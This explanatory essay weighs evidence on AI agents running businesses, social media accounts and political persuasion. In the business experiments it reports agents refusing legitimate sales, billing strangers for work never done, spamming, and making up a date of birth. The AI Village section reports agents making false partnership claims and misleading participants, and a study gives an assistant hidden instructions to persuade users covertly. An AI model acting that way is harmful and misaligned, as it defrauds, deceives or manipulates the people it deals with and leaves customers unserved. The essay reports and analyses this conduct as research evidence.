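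Ten purchases at, say, $7 each bring in $70, which would barely cover half a day's wages for a barista. On many days, Mona's computing costs are at least as high as the café's revenue. At about $70 a day, that would be roughly $25,000 a year, whereas GPT-6 Sol completes a simulated year for $104. A real café may need far more deliberation than a simulated vending machine, or Mona may be doing a lot of unnecessary work. Either way, the fees in Vending-Bench are a poor guide to what an AI manager costs.

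These two businesses could settle the forecast about a single AI-run business that stays open for 12 months with at most 12 rescues. A business can qualify even if it loses money, so either could do so as early as April 2027 if someone has kept a public log of its rescues.

### New businesses in three days

Several experiments in 2026 asked AI to find customers, starting with few or none. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent was given a computer, $350 and a working iPhone app with 61 users, and was told to grow the business as much as possible. It improved the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new customers. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the experiment had lost $447. About $100 of that came from the agent's accounts, so the rest was presumably the cost of running the AI.

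Bottleneck Labs then gave seven leading models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they earned no revenue and lost nearly $3,200, including about $2,800 in AI fees. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them. Most of the other agents were inactive most of the time, one of them for over 40 hours in a row. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and shut down the accounts.

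In the newest experiment, Andon Labs had three models each start five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The models had bank accounts, card payments, a browser and email, and they could create more agents to help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules, which banned unsolicited messages, required delivery within 24 hours and excluded products a customer could get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026, and all 15 lost money.

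| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra ranked first by profit without selling anything. It spent little on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away a paying customer it could have served. Andon Labs described Astra's strategy as "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable". Fable 5.2 was the only one that sold steadily, mostly funeral programmes and the energy reports that builders need for permits.

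Fable was closer to breaking even than its loss suggests. The balances in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show that its five businesses lost $1,013 in total, so with revenue of $698 they must have spent about $1,711. All the sales came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in

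698 × (4 / 1.7) ≈ $1,642,

which leaves a loss of $69 across all five businesses. This assumes that the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil, and it leaves out the AI's own fees, which Andon Labs did not publish. But it supports Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close.

The experiment had no human competitors, and a person who started five businesses in 77 hours would probably lose money too. A month-long version with a few human founders under the same rules would be much more informative and, at $1,000 per business, would cost little.

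### The nearest thing to a success

Taking over a business is easier than starting one, because the business already has customers. Skyfall AI bought three businesses and put its agent Steve-001 in charge. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, November 2026) reported that one had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase.

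A business can more than double its revenue and still leave its owner worse off. This would happen if a shop spent an extra $15,000 a month on adverts to raise its monthly sales from $10,000 to $22,770. Skyfall also has an interest in the result because it makes the agent, and it chose which businesses to buy. We would need to know the profit of all three businesses, and what humans did for them, to conclude that Steve-001 is a good manager.

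### Bad managers and bad locations

A business can lose money even if its manager is competent. About a fifth of new businesses in the United States close within a year and about half within five, and many that stay open lose money at first. According to technews, Andon Labs blames high rent and wages for part of the losses at its shop and café, though it also expects both to become profitable as models improve. Andon Labs signed the café's lease before handing the café over to Mona, so Mona didn't choose the location.

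Suppose a competent manager would have had a 70% chance of still losing money in that café after seven months, and an incompetent one a 95% chance. Somebody who had thought it equally likely that Mona was competent or not should then lower the probability that it is competent from 50% to

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 0.42, or 42%.

Seven months of losses are therefore weak evidence. A record of what the agent did is much stronger evidence, because the choice of location can't explain why an agent would refuse $100 for a $15 six-pack.

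Those records suggest that AI has improved most at remembering what it is doing. In 2025 Claudius forgot its pricing policy within days, but the best models now work steadily for a simulated year in Vending-Bench. Some of this improvement comes from better notes and tools. In CEO-Bench, for instance, the software clears the agent's history every simulated week and leaves only a memory file that the agent writes for itself.

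Strategy has improved less. GPT-5.6 Sol could improve an app's code, but the app gained only five users in a day, and GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing. A test with a fixed product and location doesn't reveal this weakness, since the most valuable decision in a business is often what to sell and to whom. The weakness also fits the pattern in office work, where models do well when following instructions and worse when they have to work out what the job requires.

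The honesty of AI managers shows no steady trend. Anthropic suspected that Claudius made bad deals because its training to be helpful made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. A year later, some models had the opposite fault and ignored customers who deserved refunds. The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on cartels shows that companies can train a model out of a particular habit, but they haven't shown that they can produce a manager that bargains hard and is always honest. This is more worrying for a forecast than a low score would be, because there is no steady trend to extrapolate.

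The best way to separate the manager's effect from the location's would be to have people and AIs run similar shops at the same time, with the same budgets. Andon Labs has opened Pion, the platform behind its real businesses, to outsiders as a research preview with a waiting list. If enough outsiders bring existing businesses, someone could compare each business's profit before and after an AI took over. That would make the 20-business trial easier to organise.

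### Who signs the lease and employs the staff

An AI system is not a legal person in the United States or Sweden, so it can't own a company, hold a lease or employ anyone. When a news report describes an AI that signed a lease and hired people, a company was the legal party to the lease and the employment contracts. Andon Labs signed the lease in Stockholm. The people who work in its shop and café also need an employer that can pay taxes and appear in court, which means Andon Labs or another company.

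This does not stop an AI from doing the work. For decades, US states have had laws that let a computer program make a contract even if no human looks at the terms, and the contract binds whoever was using the program. That person or company is also responsible for what the program tells people. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund.

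The practical obstacles are smaller and more frequent, such as websites that require a date of birth or acceptance of their terms of service. In Andon Labs' 15 businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept terms on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times, although the rules didn't allow it. Fable 5.2 declined to enter a false date of birth. Gemini 4 Neon made up a date of birth twice and was the most independent of the three. A test that counts requests for help would therefore reward the model that was willing to lie on forms, unless every agent has a human who can sign for it.

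Liability may matter more once AI managers are competent. Human managers can go to prison for fixing prices, and their fear of prison gives the owner some protection. An AI manager can't be punished this way, so the owner carries the whole risk. Owners therefore have a reason to keep approving prices and contracts themselves for years after they stop needing to, which would slow adoption even if AI became capable of running businesses by the early forecast dates.

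## Evidence from AI on social media

Many more people have put an AI agent in charge of a social media account than in charge of a café, because an account takes little more than an email address, while a café takes a lease, staff and a bank account. The social media results are harder to interpret, since forecasts about AI and culture often confuse four things that need separate measures: how much content AI makes, how much attention that content gets, whether it changes what people believe or imitate, and whether an agent or a human chose the message.

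| What the forecast is about | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Output | AI's share of new posts, songs or videos |
| Attention | AI content's share of the time real people spend watching, reading or listening, after removing bots |
| Influence | The difference in opinions, purchases or style between a random group that sees the content and a similar group that doesn't |
| Choice of message | The share of posts for which an agent chose both subject and wording without human instruction, according to a full log |

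Output is the easiest to count, but it is weak evidence of the other three. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes a Claude Opus agent that joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for AI agents with 37 writers. The agent wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments (99.9%), but probably almost no humans read any of them.

### Half of new music, under 1% of real listening

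The French streaming service Deezer has published figures on AI music since January 2025, when it introduced software that detects fully AI-made tracks. The table combines numbers from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* (2026). The last column shows the implied number of tracks that are not fully AI-made.

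| Month | AI tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |

In July 2026, AI-generated tracks made up more than half of daily submissions to Deezer for the first time, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*. The number of AI tracks grew 7.5-fold in 15 months while the number of other tracks hardly changed, so AI music seems to be adding to the music people upload rather than replacing it.

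Listening has grown much less. In November 2025 AI tracks made up about 0.5% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 70% of those streams fraudulent, which usually means that bots played the tracks to collect royalties. By April 2026 AI tracks had 1 to 3% of streams, with up to 85% of them fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. If the fraud rates were at those maximums, real listening to AI music went from

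0.5% × 0.30 = 0.15%

of all streams to somewhere between 0.15% and 0.45%. It may have tripled, or it may not have grown at all.

Deezer believes that fraud is the main motive for most of these uploads. Streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, as WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains, so each fake stream takes money from real musicians. Much of the AI music on Deezer was therefore never meant to reach human listeners, and its failure to reach them is little evidence of what AI could do if somebody tried.

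The comparison between uploads and streams is also unfair to AI music. Streams are spread over decades of old songs, so new tracks by unknown humans get very few of them too. Deezer also leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations, where many listeners find unfamiliar music, so its figures show how AI music does when a platform limits its exposure.

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users think they have no fully AI-made music in their playlists, while Deezer's own data show that 57% of people do. If both figures hold for the same population, at least 31% have AI music in their playlists without knowing it. One such song in a playlist of several hundred is enough to count, so AI music could still be a tiny share of listening.

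### AI musicians and influencers

A few AI music acts have found large audiences. The Velvet Sundown, an AI-made band, had about a million monthly listeners on Spotify in July 2025. The AI singer Xania Monet reached several Billboard charts later that year. In spring 2026, an AI-made song topped the iTunes charts in five countries, including the United States and Britain, according to The Slop, an AI-run news site that is not a strong source. iTunes charts count purchases, and few people still buy songs, so a modest number of buyers can put a song at the top.

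Humans played a large part in the first two acts. The makers of The Velvet Sundown described it as a synthetic project under human creative direction. Telisha Jones, a poet, writes Xania Monet's lyrics and uses a music generator to turn them into songs. These acts are good evidence that people will listen to AI-made music, but weak evidence that an AI agent could build a music career.

The same is true of Janie, a fictional student who posted on TikTok about joining a sorority at the University of Alabama. In *Your Favorite Creator Isn't Real*, an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Moore (2026) reports that Janie gained 1,300 followers within a week and averaged tens of thousands of views per video. She began as a single image generated by ChatGPT, after somebody noticed that thousands of students post such videos every August and that viewers enjoy them. Choosing that niche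 was perhaps the most valuable decision in the project, just as choosing a product is in a business. Andreessen Horowitz also invests in AI, which gives it a reason to publish an article about Janie rather than the AI personas that nobody watched.

### Truth Terminal and the problem of proving autonomy

The X account Truth Terminal became famous for seeming to act on its own. Andy Ayrey built it from a language model, and in 2024 it persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to send it $50,000 in Bitcoin. The Defiant reports that it also talked about launching its own token, which led users to interact with it in the hope of qualifying to receive some. Their interest faded until the appearance of GOAT, a cryptocurrency based on one of the account's jokes. The Daily Dot reports that by October 2024 the account had 63,400 followers and a wallet worth nearly half a million dollars, which came from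 traders of such coins.

The evidence that Truth Terminal influenced people is stronger than for most AI accounts, because some people spent money on a joke coin. But someone could buy the coin just because they expected others to buy it too, without believing or imitating anything the account posted. Some of the attention also came from people hoping for free tokens, and Andreessen's gift brought publicity that an ordinary account would not get.

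No one can confirm how independent the account was, either. Nous Research, an AI company, pointed out that as long as a human relays an AI's posts or holds its password, outsiders have to take the human's word for what the AI wrote. The company proposed having secure hardware hold the password, so that no person can post from the account. This would show that a human didn't type the posts, but not who came up with the message, because a human still writes the agent's instructions and could tell it in advance to promote a certain coin.

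### Moltbook

In late January 2026, Moltbook opened as a forum only for AI agents. Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread around the world, and many people took them as a sign that AI had begun to develop its own culture.

The security company Wiz then found an unprotected Moltbook database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, about 17,000 people owned the forum's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and the forum did not check whether a post came from an AI or from a person with a script.

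In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate human from AI decisions by looking at when accounts posted. The software behind most agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. A person can break this pattern by telling the agent to post right away. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give about 0.1, while gaps of 1, 2, 1 and 20 hours give about 1.3.

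Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were too ambiguous to classify. Li also traced six viral themes, including the religion and the manifestos, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. Li could judge the timing of the first poster for only four of the six themes. If themes began with accounts at random, and 15.3% of accounts were autonomous, the chance that none of the four would begin with an autonomous one is

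(1 − 0.153)⁴ ≈ 0.51, or 51%.

So the finding does not show that humans were better than agents at starting trends. The manifestos became one-seventh as common after a 44-hour shutdown forced owners to log their agents in again. This is better evidence of human involvement, though part of the drop may have been due to boredom with the joke.

The timing method also has problems. An agent might post irregularly because some days' discussions are more relevant to it, and a human could post on a schedule. Li had no accounts with known operators to test the method on. Promotional wording, another possible sign of human involvement, was unrelated to timing. Li also gives conflicting accounts of the shutdown, saying in one place that autonomous agents needed their owners to log them back in and in another that they didn't. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) argues more cautiously that public posts alone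 cannot show how much was human prompting. It seems safe to conclude that humans had a large part in what made Moltbook famous, but the evidence doesn't support a percentage.

Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed 4 million posts and found that a few posts got most of the attention on Moltbook, much as they do among humans. But *Agents in the Wild* (2026) calls the community an "illusion of sociality", and Li's figures support this. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% in human networks. Threads started by human-influenced accounts drew 24 comments on average, compared with 15 for those started by autonomous accounts. If agents can't yet hold other agents' attention as well as people can, they are unlikely to be better than people at holding humans' attention.

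### Agents with real goals and a public log

AI Village comes closest to a fair test of whether agents can build an audience. The project gives several leading models their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat, then sets them goals while the public watches. It publishes what the agents do, so outsiders can see how much humans helped. The table draws on Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* and the goal-by-goal log kept by AI Digest, which runs the project.

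| Goal | Result | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity, spring 2025 | $1,984 | Visitors advised the agents in chat, and viewers gave most of the money |
| Celebrate a story with 100 people, June 2025 | 23 people came | Staff told the agents to use a park and supplied a streamer, and a volunteer hosted |
| Sell merchandise, summer 2025 | About $200 | Visitors could chat with the agents for part of the time, and viewers were among the customers |
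| Run an experiment, September 2025 | 39 of 126 participants | Staff stepped in to keep the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval |
| Write newsletters, late 2025 | 98 subscribers in a week for the best one | No human chat, but viewers were among the readers |
| Raise money again, spring 2026 | $510 | No human chat |

In the first fundraiser, four agents worked for about 60 hours each, so they raised roughly $8 per agent-hour before subtracting the cost of running them. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* credits most of the useful work to one agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which set up the donation page, tweeted and sent a press release. Claude had over 400 Twitter followers by the time of the event.

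The event shows that "an AI organised it" can mean the AI did so with help. In 26 days the agents sent eight emails to venues. They then spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up, although several people told them it didn't exist. They might never have found a place without the instruction to choose a park, which counts as a rescue under the definition used for the forecasts above.

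Later agents needed less help. They stayed on task and recovered from setbacks, and the newsletter was close to fully autonomous. But the project's viewers were a ready-made audience, much as Anthropic's staff were for Claudius's office shop. Agents did badly when they approached strangers. During a project on global poverty, they emailed more than 50 charities and got no replies. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails for that project and a puzzle game. Most of these emails were sent to addresses that didn't exist, and most contained false claims about partnerships or users.

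### How an agent could gain influence

An agent's clearest advantage is that it can make many attempts quickly. A human creator may spend a week on a video that fails, while an agent could publish fifty in that time. This helps only if the attempts differ and somebody sees them. Fifty videos with the same weakness are little better than one, and one writer posted 187,270 comments on ClawPrint without becoming influential.

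Agents can also test variants. Suppose 5% of viewers share one version of a video and 6% share another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an agent needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150

viewers for each version. An account like Janie's could reach that many in a day or two. A shop chain testing a new strategy, in the earlier example, needed over 1,100 shops and a year. Fast feedback is what has made AI improve quickly at coding, so AI may get better at attracting attention sooner than it gets better at management. It does not follow that AI will quickly get better at changing beliefs, because views and shares don't measure those. A new account also has to find its first thousands of viewers before it can run such tests at all.

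Personal replies are a third route. An AI agent could write to each of its 50,000 followers, which a human creator can't do, and remember earlier conversations. Experiments on political persuasion suggest that such direct conversations can change opinions, though it is unclear whether followers would want them from an AI.

Finally, one operator can run many accounts that appear independent and make an idea look more popular than it is. On Moltbook, four accounts that posted in close coordination wrote about a third of all the comments Li collected, nearly all on one day. Their share later fell to 0.5%. Many fake accounts may distort a ranking system or mislead a journalist for a while, but the number of comments measures only output, and the Moltbook evidence doesn't show that they changed anyone's views. AI makes this tactic cheaper and the accounts more varied, which could make them harder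 to detect, but a human can still choose the message.

### What limits it

Platforms decide what most people see. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Deezer had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations and planned a switch that hides AI music from searches too. Its rules cover only fully AI-made tracks. Deezer's chief executive told Reuters that partly AI-made songs are harder to detect (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter*, 2026). An AI agent that hired a human singer might therefore escape the restrictions, and platforms that earn money from AI content may choose not to restrict it.

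Account checks stopped several agents in AI Village. Reddit suspended one for being a bot, which ended its part in the fundraiser. Most agents failed the picture puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and the Claude models were reluctant to tick a box saying "I am not a robot". Honesty also held agents back in Andon Labs' online businesses. Agents with better vision will solve the puzzles, but honest agents will still have to decide whether to tick the box, so this limit depends partly on whether platforms create a legitimate way for agents to register.

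Many people also dislike the idea of AI-made culture. In Deezer's November survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% wanted labels on AI music and 60% wanted fully AI-made songs kept out of the main charts. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the research company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November, as some people's views changed from positive to negative. About a third were indifferent. The playlist figures suggest that this dislike has less effect when people don't know what they are hearing, so reliable labels are important, and much of the resistance may disappear if AI music can't be detected.

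Even an undetectable agent would have to compete for limited attention. Deezer's total uploads rose from about 100,000 tracks a day to 170,000 in 15 months. If people still spend the same amount of time on new music, the average new track gets about 40% less listening time. Cheap production helps the first agents to use it much more than the thousandth, because by then everyone else has it too. A loyal following, a famous face or a friend's recommendation becomes more valuable, and agents mostly start without these.

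### Forecasting without a trend line

The two AI Village fundraisers show why there is no agreed trend for AI's cultural influence. Models improved greatly in the year or so between them, yet the money raised fell from $1,984 to $510. The drop is weak evidence that AI became worse at fundraising. Tekofsky suggests that less was raised because visitors could no longer help in the chat, a fundraiser by AI was no longer a novelty, and the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. GPT-5.4 barely reached ten followers on Twitter.

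Results from social media are harder to compare across models than results on fixed coding tasks, because audiences, platform rules and competitors change every month. A few hits also get most of the attention, so one lucky account can greatly change an average. Operators rarely publish logs, so it is usually unclear how much human help an account had, and two accounts with the same following may have had very different amounts.

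A forecaster can still forecast each of the four measures separately. AI will almost certainly account for a large share of music output by the end of 2028, though the exact share is uncertain. Deezer's numbers allow a rough range for attention. If real listening to AI music starts from 0.15 to 0.45% in April 2026 and doubles every year, it reaches 1 to 3% by the end of 2028. If it doubles every six months, it reaches 6 to 18%, and if it doesn't grow, it stays below half a percent. Growth depends at least as much on Deezer's recommendations as on the quality of the music. Influence and the choice of message have no data series to extend, so the best starting point is how often human creators with similar resources succeed, adjusted for the limits above and for evidence from agents with public logs.

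At the first of the four levels of competence, AI very probably already helps human creators, as Xania Monet's songs suggest, but none of these cases measures whether creators save 20% of their hours and keep their audience. At the second level, agents have shown that they can run an account with occasional rescues, but not that they can reach the required 100,000 followers. Their best documented results are a few hundred followers and about a hundred newsletter subscribers. Truth Terminal came much closer in 2024, with a much weaker model, but it doesn't qualify because of its human operator's role. No case here reaches the third level, at which agents would match typical full-time creators without rescue.

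Evidence about AI on social media could improve faster than evidence about AI in business. Twenty new AI-run accounts need no rent, stock or shop staff, so comparing them with human creators for a year would cost far less than a trial of twenty shops. The main difficulty would be persuading a platform to treat both groups alike.

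## Evidence from AI in politics

It is harder to tell whether a political campaign worked than whether a social media post did. A creator can see how a post did within hours, but a campaign gets only one result, on election day, and that result also depends on the economy, the opponent and the national mood. The best experiments on AI in politics are far larger than any on AI-run shops, but they measure opinions and small donations rather than votes.

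Politics also consists of several jobs. Campaigns persuade voters, make adverts and raise money. Governments and legislatures draft laws, take advice, negotiate and fill offices. AI isn't good enough yet for some of these jobs. Where it is good enough, the obstacle is the law or the public's unwillingness to accept AI in the role.

### Conversations with people who agreed to talk

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader who argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person. The table gives the change in ratings compared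 with a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best tenth or so of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
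| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The best debaters could win £1,000, so they had good reason to try. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

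AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. AI might therefore have a smaller lead in speech, where it could not deliver 300 words almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test phone calls or doorstep conversations, which are a large part of canvassing.

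Five to ten months later, AI's effect on the participants who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Arguments slipped into everyday use

Few voters would argue about policy with a stranger for 14 minutes unless they were paid. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot mostly for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and had registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

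One group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant, and at the end, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical vote. On that measure, the covert argument produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21.

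Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps: people have to receive a message, and then they have to accept it. Covert persuasion did badly at both. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. The effect on those people was therefore about

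0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations.

That is double the overall effect but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Part of the remaining gap is due to timing, because the open conversation came just before the final questions, while a covert argument could be weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the effect on those reached was 0.14, though this figure is rough because these people may differ from the rest. The rest of the gap, between 0.14 and the open conversation's 0.36, is probably due to the covert argument being weaker. The covert passages about basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

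The assistant did better when users had a reason to discuss the subject. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present it favourably. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Outside experiments, people seldom start such conversations with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when elections and voting made up about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%.

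Users with the altered assistant also rated it as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that used covert persuasion more aggressively would probably persuade more people but lose more customers.

Both percentages are less certain than they look. The 1-point shift has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it could be zero. The experiment would have needed roughly 37,000 people, about 14 times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. People answered the questions behind the 21-point figure right after the conversation. If that effect faded as much as AI's did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, where 14% remained, about 3 points would be left after some months.

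### From opinions to votes

Neither experiment measured votes. Participants rated policies, but voters mostly choose between candidates, often out of party loyalty. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes a study closer to an election, in which a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Changing a vote is harder still, because someone whose support rises from 20 to 24 will still vote for the other side.

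Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 2% of them stay for a full conversation, and 4% of those switch to its candidate. That gives

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.04 = 800 votes

if the conversations take place just before polling day. If they take place months earlier and 14% of the effect lasts, it gives about 110. Each switch takes a vote from the opponent too, so 800 of them change the margin by 1,600 votes, or 0.16 percentage points if everyone votes. That would decide only a very close race. The 2% is a guess, and doubling it would help the campaign exactly as much as making the AI twice as persuasive.

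Human campaigners also have difficulty persuading voters. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, Kalla and the political scientist David Broockman estimated that the average persuasive effect of campaign contact in US general elections was about zero. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, but this is less impressive given how little effect campaigning usually has.

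Public disapproval may discourage campaigns from using AI for political outreach. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines whether people in the United States and Britain consider such outreach legitimate, and describes separate penalties for trying to persuade people and for using AI. But disapproval doesn't necessarily make people harder to persuade. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about policy were just as persuasive with a label saying that AI had written them.

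A 2024 ruling by the Federal Communications Commission requires US campaigns to get people's consent before calling their mobile phones with an AI-generated voice.

### AI-made adverts in the 2026 midterms

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI was used most visibly in advertising. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) identified at least 164 AI adverts by early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gave a higher total in October and reported that over 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a count of $187 million by the journalism institute Poynter, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90%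 of the adverts.

The increase looks large partly because the 2024 total was only about $50,000. Most of the $187 million was spent on showing the adverts, and the AI itself probably cost very little. The Wesleyan count also includes adverts that AI merely "enhanced". In 2025 the tracking company AdImpact forecast about $10.8 billion of spending on political advertising for the whole election cycle, so AI-made adverts were perhaps 2% of the total.

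People at the campaigns and their allies chose the messages, and AI produced pictures, voices or video to fit. One set of adverts in the Texas Senate race portrayed the Democrat James Talarico, who later won, as a radical who defaced Bibles. Talarico answered by walking past rows of televisions playing the attacks, and by labelling another advert "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*).

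Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concludes that the adverts failed, though Republican strategists told her that campaigns are still learning how to use AI. Republicans paid for most of the AI adverts and lost heavily, but the election results are weak evidence of whether the adverts worked. Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts, or their allies might have spent the most where candidates were already in trouble.

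No published study seems to isolate the effect of AI-made adverts on votes. A good one would show an AI-made advert in some randomly chosen areas and a human-made advert with the same message in others, then compare the votes. Without the human-made advert, a researcher could not tell whether the AI or the message had made the difference.

The law restricts AI adverts very little. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, notes that there is no federal regulation of AI in politics. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws. The main restraint was that Democrats expected voters to dislike AI adverts and mostly avoided them.

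### Raising money

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tested fundraising. Participants talked by text with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 some months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

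AI is much better at asking for money than at finding people to ask. In AI Village, agents that had to find their own donors raised only $510 in their spring 2026 fundraiser, whereas the experiment supplied somebody who was ready to talk and had a free pound to give away. A political campaign has to find people willing to give their own money, and large donors often expect to meet the candidate.

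### Drafting laws and advising officials

In 2023 ChatGPT wrote an ordinance about stolen water meters that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed unanimously. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had requested it with a 49-word prompt and told his colleagues about ChatGPT's role only after the vote. So AI could write a simple law even then. But Rosário chose the problem and took the bill through the council, and an agent would also have to do both to meet the lobbying threshold suggested earlier.

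Letters and public comments are easier for AI. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent over 30,000 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some, and GPT-3, a very weak model by today's standards, wrote the rest. Legislators answered about 17% of the students' emails and 15% of GPT-3's.

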